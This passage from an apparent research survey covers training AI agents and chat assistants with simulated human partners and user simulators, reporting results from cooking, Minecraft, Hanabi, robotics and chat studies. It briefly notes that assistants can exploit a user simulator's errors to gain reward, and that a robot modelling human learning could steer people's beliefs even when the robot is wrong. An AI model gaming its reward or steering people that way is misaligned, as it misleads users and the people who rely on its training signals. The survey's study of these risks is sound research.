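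The highest score, though, went to E3T, another self-play method, in which the practice partner sometimes acts at random and the agent learns to predict what its partner will do. Jha and colleagues suggest that their own agent adapts to people even when they are playing badly, which is pleasant for them but lowers the score. But E3T's skills were narrow, and like fictitious co-play, it scored nothing in 100 new kitchens.

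### Getting more out of simulated partners

Two papers from May 2026 improve on these methods without adding human data. Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, make practice partners take detours. A program picks a state s̃ from earlier games and changes the partner's reward to

r − α / (distance from s̃ + ε),

where α sets the size of the penalty and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The partner still wants to make soup but has to find another way to do it. If blocking a state makes cooking almost impossible, as with the place where cooks pick up plates, the program chooses it less often as training goes on. The main agent practises partly with these partners and partly with copies of itself, always for the normal reward.

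In Coordination Ring, agents trained with state blocking earned 316 points with one another, while the next best method earned 175. In Counter Circuit, they earned 168 with one another and 246 with their own copies, a gap of 78 points. Fictitious co-play agents had a gap of only 4 points there but earned 107 with one another, so agents with a smaller gap can be worse partners. Forty people then played with seven kinds of agent in all five kitchens, and state blocking had the highest average score in each.

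*Adaptive Human–AI Coordination via Hierarchical Action Disentanglement* (Ahmad, Nakisa and Rastgoo, 2026) instead changes how the agent learns from its partners. One part of the agent tracks how the game is going and picks one of about six skills, and another chooses individual moves according to that skill. Without an added incentive, such systems often learn several skills that do the same thing, so the method adds a reward for KL(π(a | s, z) ‖ π(a | s)), which measures how much the moves under skill z differ from the agent's average behaviour in the same state.

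All the agents in this study practised with the same 16 varied partners, so variety can't explain the differences in their scores. With a human proxy in Cramped Room, the new agent earned 149 points and an ordinary agent earned 119. With 24 people, the new agent averaged 30% to 75% more than an earlier agent with skills, depending on the kitchen. The paper gives no measure of uncertainty for these averages. Variety may be necessary, but an agent also has to recognise which kind of partner it has.

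### A direct comparison

Yu et al., Jha et al., Kang et al. and Ahmad et al. left clone-trained agents out of their tests with people, so their results show that variety helps but not whether human data would have helped more. Liang et al. included a clone-trained agent and also combined human data with simulated partners.

Their method, GAMMA, trains a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses its input into a few numbers and then reconstructs it. Here the input is a recorded game, and the network summarises a player's style as 16 numbers, z. It then predicts the player's next action from z and the game so far. Drawing a new z for each practice game produces a new partner, whose style may fall between those in the recordings. The recordings can come from people or simulated agents. Simulated games take almost no effort to produce, so the researchers used 100,000 of them.

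To add human data, they train the network on simulated games and then fine-tune it on a few dozen human games. They calculate the average z of the human games and draw practice partners from around that average, a method they call human-adaptive sampling.

Eighty people played with nine agents in two kitchens, Counter Circuit and a new version of it in which the pair can make onion or tomato soup and adding the wrong ingredient can spoil the dish. The table gives average scores for seven of the agents. "Varied" means a population whose members earn a bonus for acting differently from one another, and "incompatible" means one whose members learn conventions that don't work together.

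| Practice partners | Human data | Counter Circuit | Two-soup kitchen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fictitious co-play population | No | 26 | 34 |
| Incompatible population | No | 57 | 27 |
| Varied population | No | 76 | 64 |
| GAMMA on the varied population | No | 81 | 88 |
| Clone | Yes | 54 | 85 |
| GAMMA on human games only | Yes | 60 | 78 |
| GAMMA with human-adaptive sampling | Yes | 91 | 93 |

Without GAMMA, the best population beats the clone by 23 points in Counter Circuit and loses to it by 21 in the two-soup kitchen. The amount of human data was similar, with 15 recordings of about 1,200 steps in Counter Circuit and 38 of about 400 in the two-soup kitchen. The choice of soup probably accounts for much of the reversal. The recordings show which soups people actually make, but simulated partners cook whatever earns the most, and the incompatible population never learned to use tomatoes.

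However, GAMMA trained on the varied population scored 88 in the two-soup kitchen without any human data, slightly more than the clone. The clone's advantage in that kitchen was therefore only over particular populations.

The fairest test of the benefit of human data compares the last row of the table with GAMMA on the varied population. Adding the human games raises the average score by 10 points in Counter Circuit and 5 in the two-soup kitchen. These differences are about 2.8 and 1.2 standard errors, judging by the published standard errors and treating the two averages as independent. The benefit is therefore fairly clear in Counter Circuit but uncertain in the two-soup kitchen. The paper's text reports improvements of 60% and 43% over the strongest earlier methods, but the scores in its table give 20% and 9%.

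These results also contradict those of Strouse and colleagues, since here the clone-trained agent did twice as well as fictitious co-play in Counter Circuit. Liang and colleagues had up to 15 recordings for that kitchen instead of five, which should have improved the clone. They also trained co-play with a population of 8 agents instead of 32, although Strouse and colleagues had found that a population of 8 did only slightly worse with a proxy. Which approach does better seems to depend heavily on how well the researchers carry out each one.

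### Do proxies pick the same winner as people?

Five of these studies tested agents with both a human proxy and real people.

| Comparison | With a proxy | With people |
|---|---|---|
| Strouse and colleagues: fictitious co-play or clone training | Co-play better | Co-play better |
| Yu and colleagues: hidden-utility self-play or a varied population, in Counter Circuit | About equal | Hidden-utility better |
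| Liang and colleagues: human-adaptive GAMMA or clone training | About equal | GAMMA better in Counter Circuit; no significant difference in the two-soup kitchen |
| Kang and colleagues: state blocking or six other methods | State blocking best in all five kitchens | State blocking best in all five kitchens |
| Ahmad and colleagues: their agent or an earlier one with skills | New agent better in all five kitchens | New agent better in all five kitchens |

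In these comparisons, tests with the proxy never favoured the wrong agent, but twice they failed to show a difference that appeared in tests with people. Yu and colleagues' agent was better at passing onions across the counter in Counter Circuit, but it may have had little chance to use this skill with a clone that plays in only a few of the ways people do. In Liang and colleagues' test, the clone-trained agent had practised with a model closely related to the proxy, which would have raised its score with the proxy and may have hidden the difference.

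Proxies are a worse guide to how high the scores will be. Ahmad and colleagues' agent earned 149 points in Cramped Room and 124 in Asymmetric Advantages with the proxy, but 118 and 198 with people. The games with people may have differed in length from those with the proxy, but that wouldn't explain why the order of the two kitchens reversed unless length also varied between kitchens.

### When recordings add something

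An agent trained in a variety of situations can learn whatever follows from the rules of the game, such as how to use the second pot, how to get round someone who is standing still, or why an even-numbered bulb means a cat. The 2019 self-play agents were bad at several of these things, and the later studies show that an agent can learn them from partners that are nothing like people. Carroll and colleagues were therefore partly right to doubt their own result. Their clone probably helped in part because it was slow and erratic.

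Recordings are more useful where the rules leave several options open and people tend to choose one of them, as when deciding which soup to make. Designers can sometimes guess the options, as Yu and colleagues did with tomatoes, and train for all of them. Signals are harder to guess, because an onion left on a counter could mean almost anything. Human data should therefore help most with signals, but evidence is lacking, since *OvercookedV2* tested neither clones nor people in its signalling kitchens.

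Liang and colleagues' results suggest that a few dozen human games may be enough to choose which styles of play an agent practises with, even when they are far too few to train a good clone. A clone has to learn from those games what people do in every situation, including the many that the games don't contain. In human-adaptive GAMMA, simulated games supply most of that behaviour, and the human games mainly guide the choice of styles. The styles still come largely from simulated agents, so the method could miss a human habit that resembles none of them.

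## How much does behaviour change once an assistant is present?

All the recordings used for the cooking clones are of two people sharing a kitchen, so they can't show how a cook's behaviour changes when a helper is present. Measuring that takes recordings of people doing the same task with and without help. Laidlaw and colleagues made a small set of these for their Minecraft assistant. Five players built houses in nine sessions alone and nine with an experienced Minecraft player as a helper. Only the players saw the blueprint, which was shown as a transparent overlay. The player and helper could watch each other's actions but had no other way to communicate.

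The researchers fitted one clone to the solo sessions, one to the assisted sessions and one to all 18 sessions. They then made a hybrid from each clone by adding a search for high-reward actions. Two near-optimal models learned to build alone by reinforcement learning, without recordings, one using PPO, a standard algorithm, and the other using AlphaZero. The table gives each model's cross-entropy on real players' actions and the share of a house it built on its own.

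| Human model | Loss on solo play | Loss on assisted play | Built in 3 minutes | Built in 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near-optimal (PPO) | 12.23 | 12.24 | 79% | 100% |
| Near-optimal (AlphaZero) | 6.85 | 6.52 | 82% | 100% |
| Clone, solo sessions | 2.11 | 2.15 | 8% | 58% |
| Clone, assisted sessions | 2.13 | 2.06 | 10% | 71% |
| Clone, all sessions | 1.89 | 1.99 | 9% | 71% |
| Hybrid, solo sessions | 2.18 | 2.37 | 25% | 82% |
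| Hybrid, assisted sessions | 2.25 | 2.29 | 26% | 92% |
| Hybrid, all sessions | 1.98 | 2.20 | 26% | 91% |
| Real players | – | – | 25% | 95% |

### How large is the shift?

The solo clone's loss rises only from 2.11 to 2.15 when the player has a helper. It typically gave the player's actual move a probability of about 12.1% in solo play and 11.6% in assisted play.

This rise could mean that the clone is less suited to assisted play, or that assisted play is harder for any model to predict. Comparing two clones on the same sessions rules out the second explanation. On assisted play, the solo clone scores 2.15 and the assisted clone 2.06, so training on the wrong kind of session worsens the score by 0.09. On solo play, it worsens the score by 0.02.

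The amount of data mattered more. Adding the nine assisted sessions to the solo clone's training data lowered its loss by 0.22 even on solo play. It also helped to randomly swap block types in the recordings, so that a clone would learn to build a wall out of any material. Without this step, the loss of the clone fitted to all sessions rose by 0.52 on solo play and 0.37 on assisted play.

The result is much milder than the worst case that coverage ratios allow. No solo recording contains a second player, so every assisted state is new to the solo clone and the ratio is infinite. But building next to someone is mostly the same as building alone, and the clone's predictions carried over to assisted play.

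Even with a small average gap, behaviour could change a lot in a few steps. If the helper made a difference in only 5% of steps, an average gap of 0.09 would mean a gap of 1.8 in each of them. The solo clone would then give the player's move about a sixth of the probability that the assisted clone gives it. Those steps might include the ones that matter most to an assistant, such as when a player leaves half a foundation for the helper to dig. There are also only nine sessions of each kind, from five people, so differences between players or houses could easily account for a gap of 0.02, and perhaps for one of 0.09.

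### Good predictions from a slow builder

The solo clone predicts solo play slightly better than the assisted clone does, but it builds only 58% of a house in 20 minutes, compared with 71% for the assisted clone and 95% for real players. The loss doesn't reflect these shortfalls because each prediction it scores follows a real player's actions, not the model's own.

Suppose a player walks straight across the building site, and at each move a clone assigns probability 0.75 to a step forward and 0.25 to a step back. Its log loss is only 0.29 per step. But in simulation, the clone advances half a step per move on average, so it typically takes twice as long as the player to cross.

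After three minutes, the solo clone has built 8% of the house, while real players have built 25%. After ten minutes, the figures are 30% and 80%. Laidlaw and colleagues suspect that compounding error causes the gap, but the clone has built only roughly a third as much as real players by the three-minute mark, so it may be slow or indecisive from the start.

This slowness can cause a distribution shift of its own. After ten minutes, a real player has nearly finished the house, while the solo clone is still less than a third of the way through. An assistant that practises with this clone will see too many barely started houses and too few that need only a roof and decorations.

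### Search guided by a clone

The hybrid corrects the clone's pace by using piKL. Hu, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning*, give the resulting probability of an action a as

P(a) ∝ clone(a) · exp(Q(a) / λ),

where Q(a) is the total reward that the search expects after a. Suppose the clone gives a 40% chance to placing a correct block and 60% to wandering about, and the search values placing the block 1 point higher. With λ = 1, the chance of placing it rises to 64%. With λ = 0.5 it is 83%, and with λ = 10 it is only 42%, close to the clone's own figure.

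In Minecraft, the hybrid uses a tree search that starts from the clone's probabilities. A setting called c_PUCT works roughly like λ, with higher values making the hybrid follow the clone more closely. Laidlaw and colleagues tried three values with the clone fitted to all sessions.

| Setting | Loss on solo play | Loss on assisted play | Difference | Built in 3 minutes | Built in 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
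| 10 | 2.28 | 2.61 | 0.33 | 39% | 92% |
| 30 | 1.98 | 2.20 | 0.22 | 26% | 91% |
| 50 | 1.91 | 2.08 | 0.17 | 21% | 88% |
| Clone without search | 1.89 | 1.99 | 0.10 | 9% | 71% |

They chose 30 because it comes close to the human pace without losing much accuracy. However, the more the hybrid relies on search, the worse it does on assisted play compared with solo play. The loss of the hybrid built on solo data rises from 2.18 to 2.37 when a helper is present, nearly five times the rise for the solo clone.

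The likely cause is that the hybrid's search assumes the other player will do nothing. A real player who sees the helper digging the foundation can start on a wall, while the hybrid plans as if it had to dig the whole foundation itself. The losses fit this explanation. Adding search raises the loss by 0.07 to 0.12 on solo play and by 0.21 to 0.23 on assisted play, whichever sessions the clone learned from. The researchers didn't test the explanation directly, but if it is right, more recordings would not remove most of the hybrid's extra error, while a search that accounted for the helper's actions might.

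Search can also improve predictions. Jacob and colleagues found that it raised a clone's accuracy in predicting the moves of fairly strong chess players from 53.2% to 54.3%, and those of professional Go players from 57.8% to 58.5%. Good players plan ahead, so a model that also plans can predict their moves better. A chess search also takes the opponent's replies into account, unlike the Minecraft search, which ignores the helper.

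### Which human model trains the best assistant?

Laidlaw and colleagues trained one assistant with each of the eight human models, then tested every assistant with every model for 100 sessions. The next table gives the results for one simulated player, the hybrid fitted to all sessions. This player finished 90% to 94% of the house with every assistant, so the fewer blocks it placed or broke, the more work the assistant saved it.

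| Model the assistant trained with | Blocks the simulated player placed or broke |
|---|---|
| No assistant | 250 |
| Near-optimal (PPO) | 230 |
| Near-optimal (AlphaZero) | 215 |
| Clone, solo sessions | 208 |
| Clone, assisted sessions | 204 |
| Clone, all sessions | 204 |
| Hybrid, solo sessions | 192 |
| Hybrid, assisted sessions | 187 |
| Hybrid, all sessions | 183 |

Training the model on assisted recordings instead of solo ones saves the player 4 or 5 actions, which is well within the margin of error for 100 sessions. Replacing a clone with a hybrid saves 16 to 21 actions. So the kind of model seems to matter more than whether a helper was present in the recordings.

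But the simulated player here is itself a hybrid, which favours assistants trained with hybrids. When the researchers tested the assistants with the clone fitted to all sessions, the advantage disappeared. That clone needed 163 to 166 actions with the clone-trained assistants and 159 to 171 with the hybrid-trained ones. The case for hybrids therefore depends on real players being more like hybrids than clones. Real players' pace is closer to that of the hybrids, but clones predict their individual actions better.

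As with the cooking proxies, these tests also can't reveal a habit that is missing from all the recordings.

### Sixteen players and an unfamiliar partner

In the user study, 16 people each built one house five times. After a practice round, they built it alone, with the planning assistant, with an imitation assistant and with a human expert, in varying orders. The planning assistant had trained with the hybrid fitted to all sessions. The imitation assistant had learned from 10,000 simulated building sessions before learning to copy the recorded helper. Laidlaw and colleagues made sure that neither the assistants nor the human expert had seen the houses before.

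| Helper | Helpfulness out of 5 | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Planning assistant | 3.1 | ± 0.4 |
| Imitation assistant | 1.7 | ± 0.3 |
| Human expert | 4.0 | ± 0.5 |

With the planning assistant, players also placed and broke significantly fewer blocks than when they built alone (p < 0.05). They were impressed that it learned from corrections, and they found the imitation assistant no help. So a human model fitted to 18 sessions was good enough to train an assistant that helped strangers. But the study doesn't show whether the assisted recordings contributed to this, because players tried only one planning assistant. They might have given the same rating to one trained with the solo hybrid.

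The helper in the recordings was a person, so the AI was a new kind of partner for both the human model and the players. The recordings show how people respond to a human helper's mistakes, but the AI may make different ones. The measured rise in loss is also the effect of adding a human helper, and adding an AI instead could have a larger or smaller effect. Comparing the same clone's loss on participants' solo sessions and on their sessions with the AI would measure the AI's effect directly.

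*Social Cooperation in Conversational AI Agents* (2025) argues that even small differences between an AI assistant and a human one can change how people behave. In its hypothetical example, an office assistant keeps sending terse updates despite repeated guidance, and the user eventually abandons it. Users may also start to withhold information. An assistant trained only on conversations between people may have had no examples of this, so it may not have learned to respond with follow-up questions.

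Hu and colleagues describe a similar risk for agents that train against a clone. Such an agent can develop conventions that don't appear in the clone's training recordings, so the clone's response to them is essentially arbitrary. People who encounter these conventions may abandon their usual way of playing, or quit because they think their partner makes no sense.

One test used the card game Hanabi, where the maximum score is 25, and a clone trained on 235,000 games between people. The clone scored 19.7 with a copy of itself. An agent trained to score as high as possible with the clone averaged 23.2 with it, but 16.7 with 56 real players. Much of this drop may be due to the players' skill and the game's scoring rather than strange conventions, since the players ranged from newcomers to experts and a team that makes three wrong plays loses all its points. The scores of the 14 experts are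 more informative. These players averaged 23.1 with other experts, 16.9 with the clone-trained agent and 19.3 with an agent that used piKL for both its human model and its own play. The margins of error are wide, and the difference between the two AI agents could be due to chance.

### When people learn the assistant's habits

In a separate experiment, expert Hanabi players alternated between the same two agents for up to 20 games and knew which one they were playing with. They averaged 21.2 points with the clone-trained agent and 22.2 with the piKL agent (p = 0.097), both higher than in the experts' single games. Scores could have risen because the players learned the agents' habits, as happened when people learned to keep out of the way of a cook trained by self-play. But the two experiments may have attracted different experts, and the average from the single games is imprecise.

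People's behaviour can also change because they learn how an assistant works. Tian, Tomizuka and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Modeling and Influencing the Dynamics of Human Learning*, studied people steering a robot arm with their index finger. The arm drifted to one side, and people had to work out how to compensate. The researchers modelled this with two equations:

P(u | x, θₜ) ∝ exp(Q(x, u; θₜ))

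θₜ₊₁ = f(θ₀, everything seen and done so far)

Here x is the arm's position, u is the person's command and θₜ is what the person believes at step t about how the arm moves. According to the first equation, people usually choose commands that would work well if their belief were right. The second describes how each arm movement they see changes their belief. Nobody can observe a belief directly, so the researchers trained a neural network, f, to make the recorded commands as probable as possible.

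If a clone takes only x as input, a change in θ is response shift. Adding θ to the input would make the same change covariate shift, but the assistant would then have to estimate θ, which it can't observe.

Once a robot has such a model, it can plan actions that teach the person. Suppose the arm drifts by 3 cm per move, and a person who expects no drift corrects half of their error after each move. They will expect 1.5 cm after one move and 2.25 cm after two. If the robot doubles the drift to 6 cm on the first move, they will expect the correct 3 cm after that move. In the study, the arm carried out the average of the person's command and the robot's, and the robot's reward penalised both the person's misunderstanding and its own interference. The robot began by exaggerating the drift, as in this example.

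Tian and colleagues fitted their model to 12 people who learned without help, then tested the teaching robot on 10 others, who each spent about three minutes with it and three minutes with a robot that didn't teach. Their commands were closer to optimal with the teaching robot (p = 0.001), but in surveys they reported no significant improvement in their performance (p = 0.689) or their understanding of the robot (p = 0.299). Surveys can therefore miss a response shift that is clear from people's actions.

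The model of learning can suffer from distribution shift too. It was trained on data from people practising without help, but the robot then used it to predict people while altering their movements. This worked well enough in a task lasting a few minutes. In simulations, the researchers covered more situations by recording learners while the robot acted at random.

The simulations also show what can happen when a robot ignores the fact that people learn. In one, a simulated person steers towards one of three trays without noticing that only one has enough room. A robot that assumes the person will never change their mind pushes gently towards the tray with room, then gives up and follows their commands. A robot that models how the person learns pushes harder at first. The person changes their mind, and the robot needs to help less later. This is useful if the robot is right about the trays,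 but the same method would change the person's mind just as well if the robot were wrong.

Researchers know less about what happens when both sides keep adapting. *Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), a review, counts 12 works on people adapting to AI, eight on AI adapting to people and seven on mutual adaptation. It finds almost no attempts to measure whether adaptation makes the pair work better over time. *When Both Sides Adapt* (2026) explains that each prompt in a conversation depends on the earlier answers, so one bad answer can affect the rest of the conversation, and people may carry what they learned into the next conversation.

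*The Belief Update Gate* (2026) provides some of the necessary data. In the study, 240 people completed a total of 7,200 trials in grammar, travel planning and questions about images. In each trial, they saw an AI's recommendation, decided whether to rely on it, learned whether it was correct and then reported how likely they thought the AI was to be right in future. Researchers can use these data to study how trust changes from one trial to the next, though each person made only ten decisions per type of task.

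### Care robots and real bodies

A robot that washes or feeds someone also needs a model of that person's body. Erickson, Gu and Kemp (2020), in *Assistive VR Gym*, tested robots that had practised only on simulated people. Each robot had practised feeding someone, giving them a drink, scratching an itch and washing an arm, with 50,000 attempts at each task. Eight able-bodied volunteers then put on virtual-reality headsets and took the simulated person's place. The study compared the PR2, a robot that stands next to the person, with the Jaco, an arm attached to the wheelchair or table.

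| Robot | Success with simulated people | Success with real people | Success with real people after revised training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PR2 | 46% | 50% | 55% |
| Jaco | 46% | 16% | 37% |

With real people, the Jaco succeeded only at feeding. In one failed attempt to scratch an itch, it moved behind the wheelchair. The PR2's average hardly changed, but the robot never washed enough of anyone's arm to count as a success, and sometimes it moved away from the person. Each single-task figure comes from eight people, so the averages are rough.

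The simulated people were body models of average height that held one pose for the whole attempt and never bent at the waist, whereas real people varied in height and leaned. Erickson and colleagues therefore varied the simulated torsos by 20 cm, bent the waists by up to 10 degrees in each direction, and retrained the robots. This more than doubled the Jaco's success rate, and the volunteers now tended to agree that the robots had helped them.

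Most of this mismatch existed before any robot moved. The original simulation had the wrong torso height for the volunteers, which is a population mismatch. Leaning is harder to classify, because people may lean towards a spoon that stops short or away from an arm that comes too close. The study shows how badly a robot can perform with real people when its simulated people are wrong, but not how much of the error the robot causes. Tests in simulation did not reveal the problem, because the original and revised robots performed about equally well with simulated people.

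## Do assistants trained on simulated users meet the same problem?

Developers of chat assistants also train them with simulated users, because real ones are too slow and expensive. *UserRL* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2025) estimates that one of its training runs needs about 4 million user replies. A language model writes those replies, and the assistant learns from how the conversations turn out.

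### How the training works

Let cₜ be the conversation up to the user's latest message and aₜ the assistant's reply to it. The next state is the same conversation with the reply and the user's next message, uₜ₊₁, added. Its probability is

P(cₜ₊₁ | cₜ, aₜ) = ĥ(uₜ₊₁ | z, cₜ, aₜ),

where ĥ is now the user simulator and z is a short description of what the user wants. In the cooking game, a clone supplied only part of the dynamics, since the game's own rules correctly determined how soup cooks and where the walls are. In open conversation, the simulator supplies everything the assistant doesn't write itself, so there is nothing else in the environment to limit its errors.

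In the experiment by Suh and colleagues, a simulated conversation lasts up to five user messages. Two language-model judges then each score the whole conversation from 0 to 10, and the average is the reward. The simulator and the judges are given the user's goal, but the assistant has to infer it.

The training algorithm, GRPO, runs several conversations for the same task and compares each reward with the group's:

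advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation.

If four conversations score 5, 6, 6 and 9, their advantages are −1, −0.33, −0.33 and 1.67. The algorithm makes the replies in the last conversation more likely and those in the other three less likely. Every reply in a conversation gets the same advantage, including any bad replies in a good conversation.

### Role-played and fine-tuned users

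A role-played user is an assistant model instructed to act as a user. It has learned from a great deal of human writing, but nobody has fitted it to the way people talk to assistants. Only a user simulator fine-tuned on real users' messages is a clone. Suh and colleagues trained theirs on 268,636 English conversations with ChatGPT, and it had some of the usual faults of clones. For example, it sometimes repeated its previous message, and a program then made it try again with slightly more randomness. The 2019 cooking clones similarly took a random step when they got stuck.

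The difference helps identify what went wrong, because a role-played user can be unrealistic from its first message, whatever the assistant does. Suh and colleagues call the resulting mismatch a distribution shift, since the assistant trains with one kind of user and then meets another, but the assistant didn't cause it. The assistant can cause a shift only if the simulated user was fine-tuned on recordings of people, because it can then lead people to behave differently from those recordings.

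### What people preferred

Suh and colleagues trained one assistant with each of four simulators and kept everything else the same. All four simulators used the same 14-billion-parameter model, and all the assistants started as the same 3-billion-parameter model, which is small by current standards. They first tested the assistants on WildBench, a set of 1,024 real conversations. The assistant writes the last reply in each conversation, and other models check it against a list of about 11 requirements.

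| Simulated user in training | Opening messages | Requirements met | Win rate over the starting assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting assistant) | – | 51.1% | – |
| Role-played | Invented | 53.6% | 55.4% |
| Role-played | Real | 56.6% | 59.9% |
| Role-played with varied personas | Real | 57.7% | 61.3% |
| Fine-tuned | Real | 61.5% | 68.4% |

Real opening messages alone account for 3.0 points of the 7.9-point gap between the simplest role-played user and the fine-tuned one. WildBench also gives the fine-tuned user some advantage, because the benchmark's conversations come from the same collection as the simulator's training data, though from a different part.

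The user study doesn't have this bias. 283 people recruited through Prolific worked on a blog post, a personal statement or a piece of creative writing with two unnamed assistants. For at least five turns, they saw both replies side by side, chose the better one and continued from there.

| Comparison | Win rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with role-played user, against starting assistant | 50.6% | 46.5–54.9% |
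| Trained with fine-tuned user, against starting assistant | 58.1% | 54.3–61.8% |
| Trained with fine-tuned user, against trained with role-played user | 57.3% | 53.4–61.1% |

During training, the judges' average score for the assistant's conversations with the role-played user rose from 68.5 to 88.5 on a scale of 0 to 100, but people noticed no improvement. This is the clearest sign that chat assistants have the same problem as the cooking agents, which also did much better with their practice partners than with people.

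The study provides less evidence about how much of the benefit comes from fine-tuning. Its role-played user was the simplest one and invented its own opening messages, so the fine-tuned user's real openings may explain part of the difference. The participants also did only writing tasks. On WildBench, the assistant trained with the fine-tuned user had its largest lead in creative writing, where it scored 12.9 points higher than the one trained with the simplest role-played user. It had no significant lead in maths or coding. Each conversation in the study continued from the preferred reply, so neither assistant fully determined its course. Someone who uses a single assistant for an hour could end up further from the recordings.

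A later experiment found much smaller differences between simulators. In *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback*, Naous, Boutilier and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned simulators to write a private assessment of the assistant's last reply before writing the user's next message. Each assessment includes a thought, a rating from 1 to 5 and a note on whether the assistant followed instructions. The recorded users had left no such assessments, so a Gemini model wrote them. The researchers then trained a 1.5-billion-parameter assistant with several simulators.

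| Simulated user | Source of reward | WildBench requirements met |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting assistant) | – | 28.8% |
| Role-played | Judge | 39.8% |
| Fine-tuned | Judge | 40.6% |
| Fine-tuned with private assessments | Judge | 41.1% |
| Fine-tuned with private assessments | Simulator's own ratings | 41.4% |

With a judge, fine-tuning adds 0.8 points here, which is within the variation of up to about 1 point between repeated runs of the same test. The closest comparison in the earlier experiment, with real opening messages for both users, showed a gain of 4.9 points. The difference could be due to the smaller models or to the rewards, which here apply to single replies instead of whole conversations.

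Using the simulator's own ratings cuts the computation by more than half, but the simulator then supplies both the dynamics and the reward. An assistant could therefore gain reward from errors in the ratings as well as in the messages. For conversations about maths and writing, this simulator's ratings had a correlation of only 0.38 with those of real people, though the correlation was lower still, at 0.24, for a model of the same size role-playing the user.

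### Does a bigger simulator help?

A more capable model makes a better fine-tuned user but not necessarily a better role-played one. Suh and colleagues replaced the model behind their best role-played user with two newer ones, of 14 and 32 billion parameters. The resulting assistants met 57.5% and 59.2% of the WildBench requirements, compared with 57.7% for the assistant trained with the original user, and neither change was significant. Assistants trained with fine-tuned users of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters met 60.7%, 61.5% and 64.8%. Going from 7 to 14 billion parameters made no clear difference, but the assistant trained with the 32-billion-parameter user beat the one trained with the 14-billion-parameter user 56.8% of the time.

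The larger clones also predicted real users better, with perplexity on unseen conversations falling from 4.85 to 4.22 and then 4.01 as size increased. A perplexity of 4 means that the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing between four equally likely words or word fragments. The researchers suspect that a stronger role-playing model writes more fluently without becoming more like a user. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* similarly found that, outside the GPT family, models that people rate highly as assistants were not reliably better at imitating customers.

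### Tests with unfamiliar simulators

Few developers can run a study with hundreds of people. A cheaper check is the conversational version of cross-play, which pairs each assistant with simulated users it wasn't trained with. Suh and colleagues paired each assistant with all their simulators and with an extra one, fine-tuned on a separate set of conversations, most of them with the later models GPT-4o and GPT-4.1-mini. The table shows the judges' scores out of 100.

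| Simulated user in the test | Starting assistant | Trained with simplest role-played user | Trained with personas | Trained with fine-tuned user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simplest role-played | 68.5 | 88.5 | 87.6 | 88.7 |
| Role-played with personas | 63.1 | 79.8 | 83.8 | 84.8 |
| Fine-tuned | 60.9 | 72.9 | 80.3 | 82.5 |
| Fine-tuned on later conversations | 61.1 | 73.0 | 76.8 | 82.8 |

Scores in different rows aren't comparable, because assistants score higher with cooperative users. Within each row, the assistant trained with the fine-tuned user has the top score. The assistant trained with the simplest role-played user matches it when both are tested with that role-played user, but scores about 10 points lower with either fine-tuned user. The gap also tends to grow during a conversation with the fine-tuned user. Every assistant does worse in later turns, but scores fall faster for an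 assistant trained with a role-played user.

These tests ranked the trained assistants in the same order as people did, but overstated their improvement. When tested with the fine-tuned user, the assistant trained with the simplest role-played user scored 12 points higher than the starting assistant, while people found the two equally good. The judges stayed the same when the user changed, so some of the 12 points may reflect the judges' preferences.

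In *MIMESIS*, Phan, Huynh and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test of this kind with current models. They trained a 9-billion-parameter simulator on real conversations and users' own reports of what they were thinking, then used reinforcement learning to teach it 13 habits of real users, such as gradually changing the requirements or not answering a clarifying question. They trained one assistant with this simulator and another with GPT-5.5 playing the user. Across eight kinds of task and nine unfamiliar simulated users, the first assistant averaged 29.5 points and the second 26.1. The first scored higher with every user, including GPT-5.6, which might have been expected to suit the assistant trained with GPT-5.5.

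No people took part in that comparison, and it does not show why the simulator helped. The simulator resembles real users more closely, but it also makes training more varied and more difficult. The cooking experiments had the same ambiguity, and variety explained a good part of the benefit there.

### When assistants outgrow the recordings

Suh and colleagues fine-tuned their simulated user on conversations recorded no later than May 2024. An assistant better than the models of that time replies differently, so its users reach points that few people reached in the recorded conversations.

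The size of this covariate shift depends only on the assistants. The probability of a conversation is the product of the probabilities of all the user's messages and all the assistant's replies. If users respond to the same conversation in the same way as before, their part cancels when one compares the new assistant with the old one:

P_new(conversation) / P_old(conversation) = Π π_new(aₜ | cₜ) / π_old(aₜ | cₜ),

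where the product runs over the assistant's replies and π is each assistant's policy. Suppose the old assistant asked a clarifying question in 5% of its replies and the new one does so in 50%, independently each time. Two such questions in a row become 100 times as common, rising from 0.25% of two-reply exchanges to 25%, and three in a row become 1,000 times as common. The simulator has seen very few people answer a third question, and it could be too patient or not patient enough.

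Suh and colleagues acknowledge that as training changes the assistant, conversations can move to situations where the simulator is unrealistic, and the assistant can then exploit the simulator's mistakes. This is the same problem as selecting overestimated plans, but with replies instead of plans. Their results suggest that the damage was limited over five turns, since people preferred the assistant trained this way. It also did well with the simulator fitted to later conversations, but that simulator is itself a clone, and GPT-4o is no longer a recent assistant. A more direct test would compare how well the old simulator predicts what real users write to newer assistants with how well it predicts what they wrote to the old ones.

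*ConvApparel* (Meshi, Balog and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to such a test. The researchers recorded 897 paid participants in 4,146 conversations with a clothes-shopping assistant. A good assistant handled about 80% of the tasks, and a deliberately bad one handled the other 20%. The bad assistant misread keywords, dwelt on trivia and searched the catalogue using only part of each item's description. Average frustration was 0.06 with the good assistant and 0.16 with the bad one, while satisfaction fell from 0.38 to 0.23. The researchers pair a simulator with an assistant unlike those in its data and check whether its behaviour changes as people's did, which they call counterfactual validation.

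The researchers tested three simulated users: one that was role-played, one that looked up three similar real conversations before each message, and one fine-tuned on real conversations. All three were noticeably unrealistic, but the two that used human data adapted better to the unfamiliar assistant. So a model that imitates users doesn't necessarily fail in situations its data doesn't cover. However, switching from a good assistant to a bad one mostly brings out complaints, which are common in any collection of conversations. Switching to a much better assistant might bring out behaviour that nobody has recorded.

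### How far are simulated users from people?

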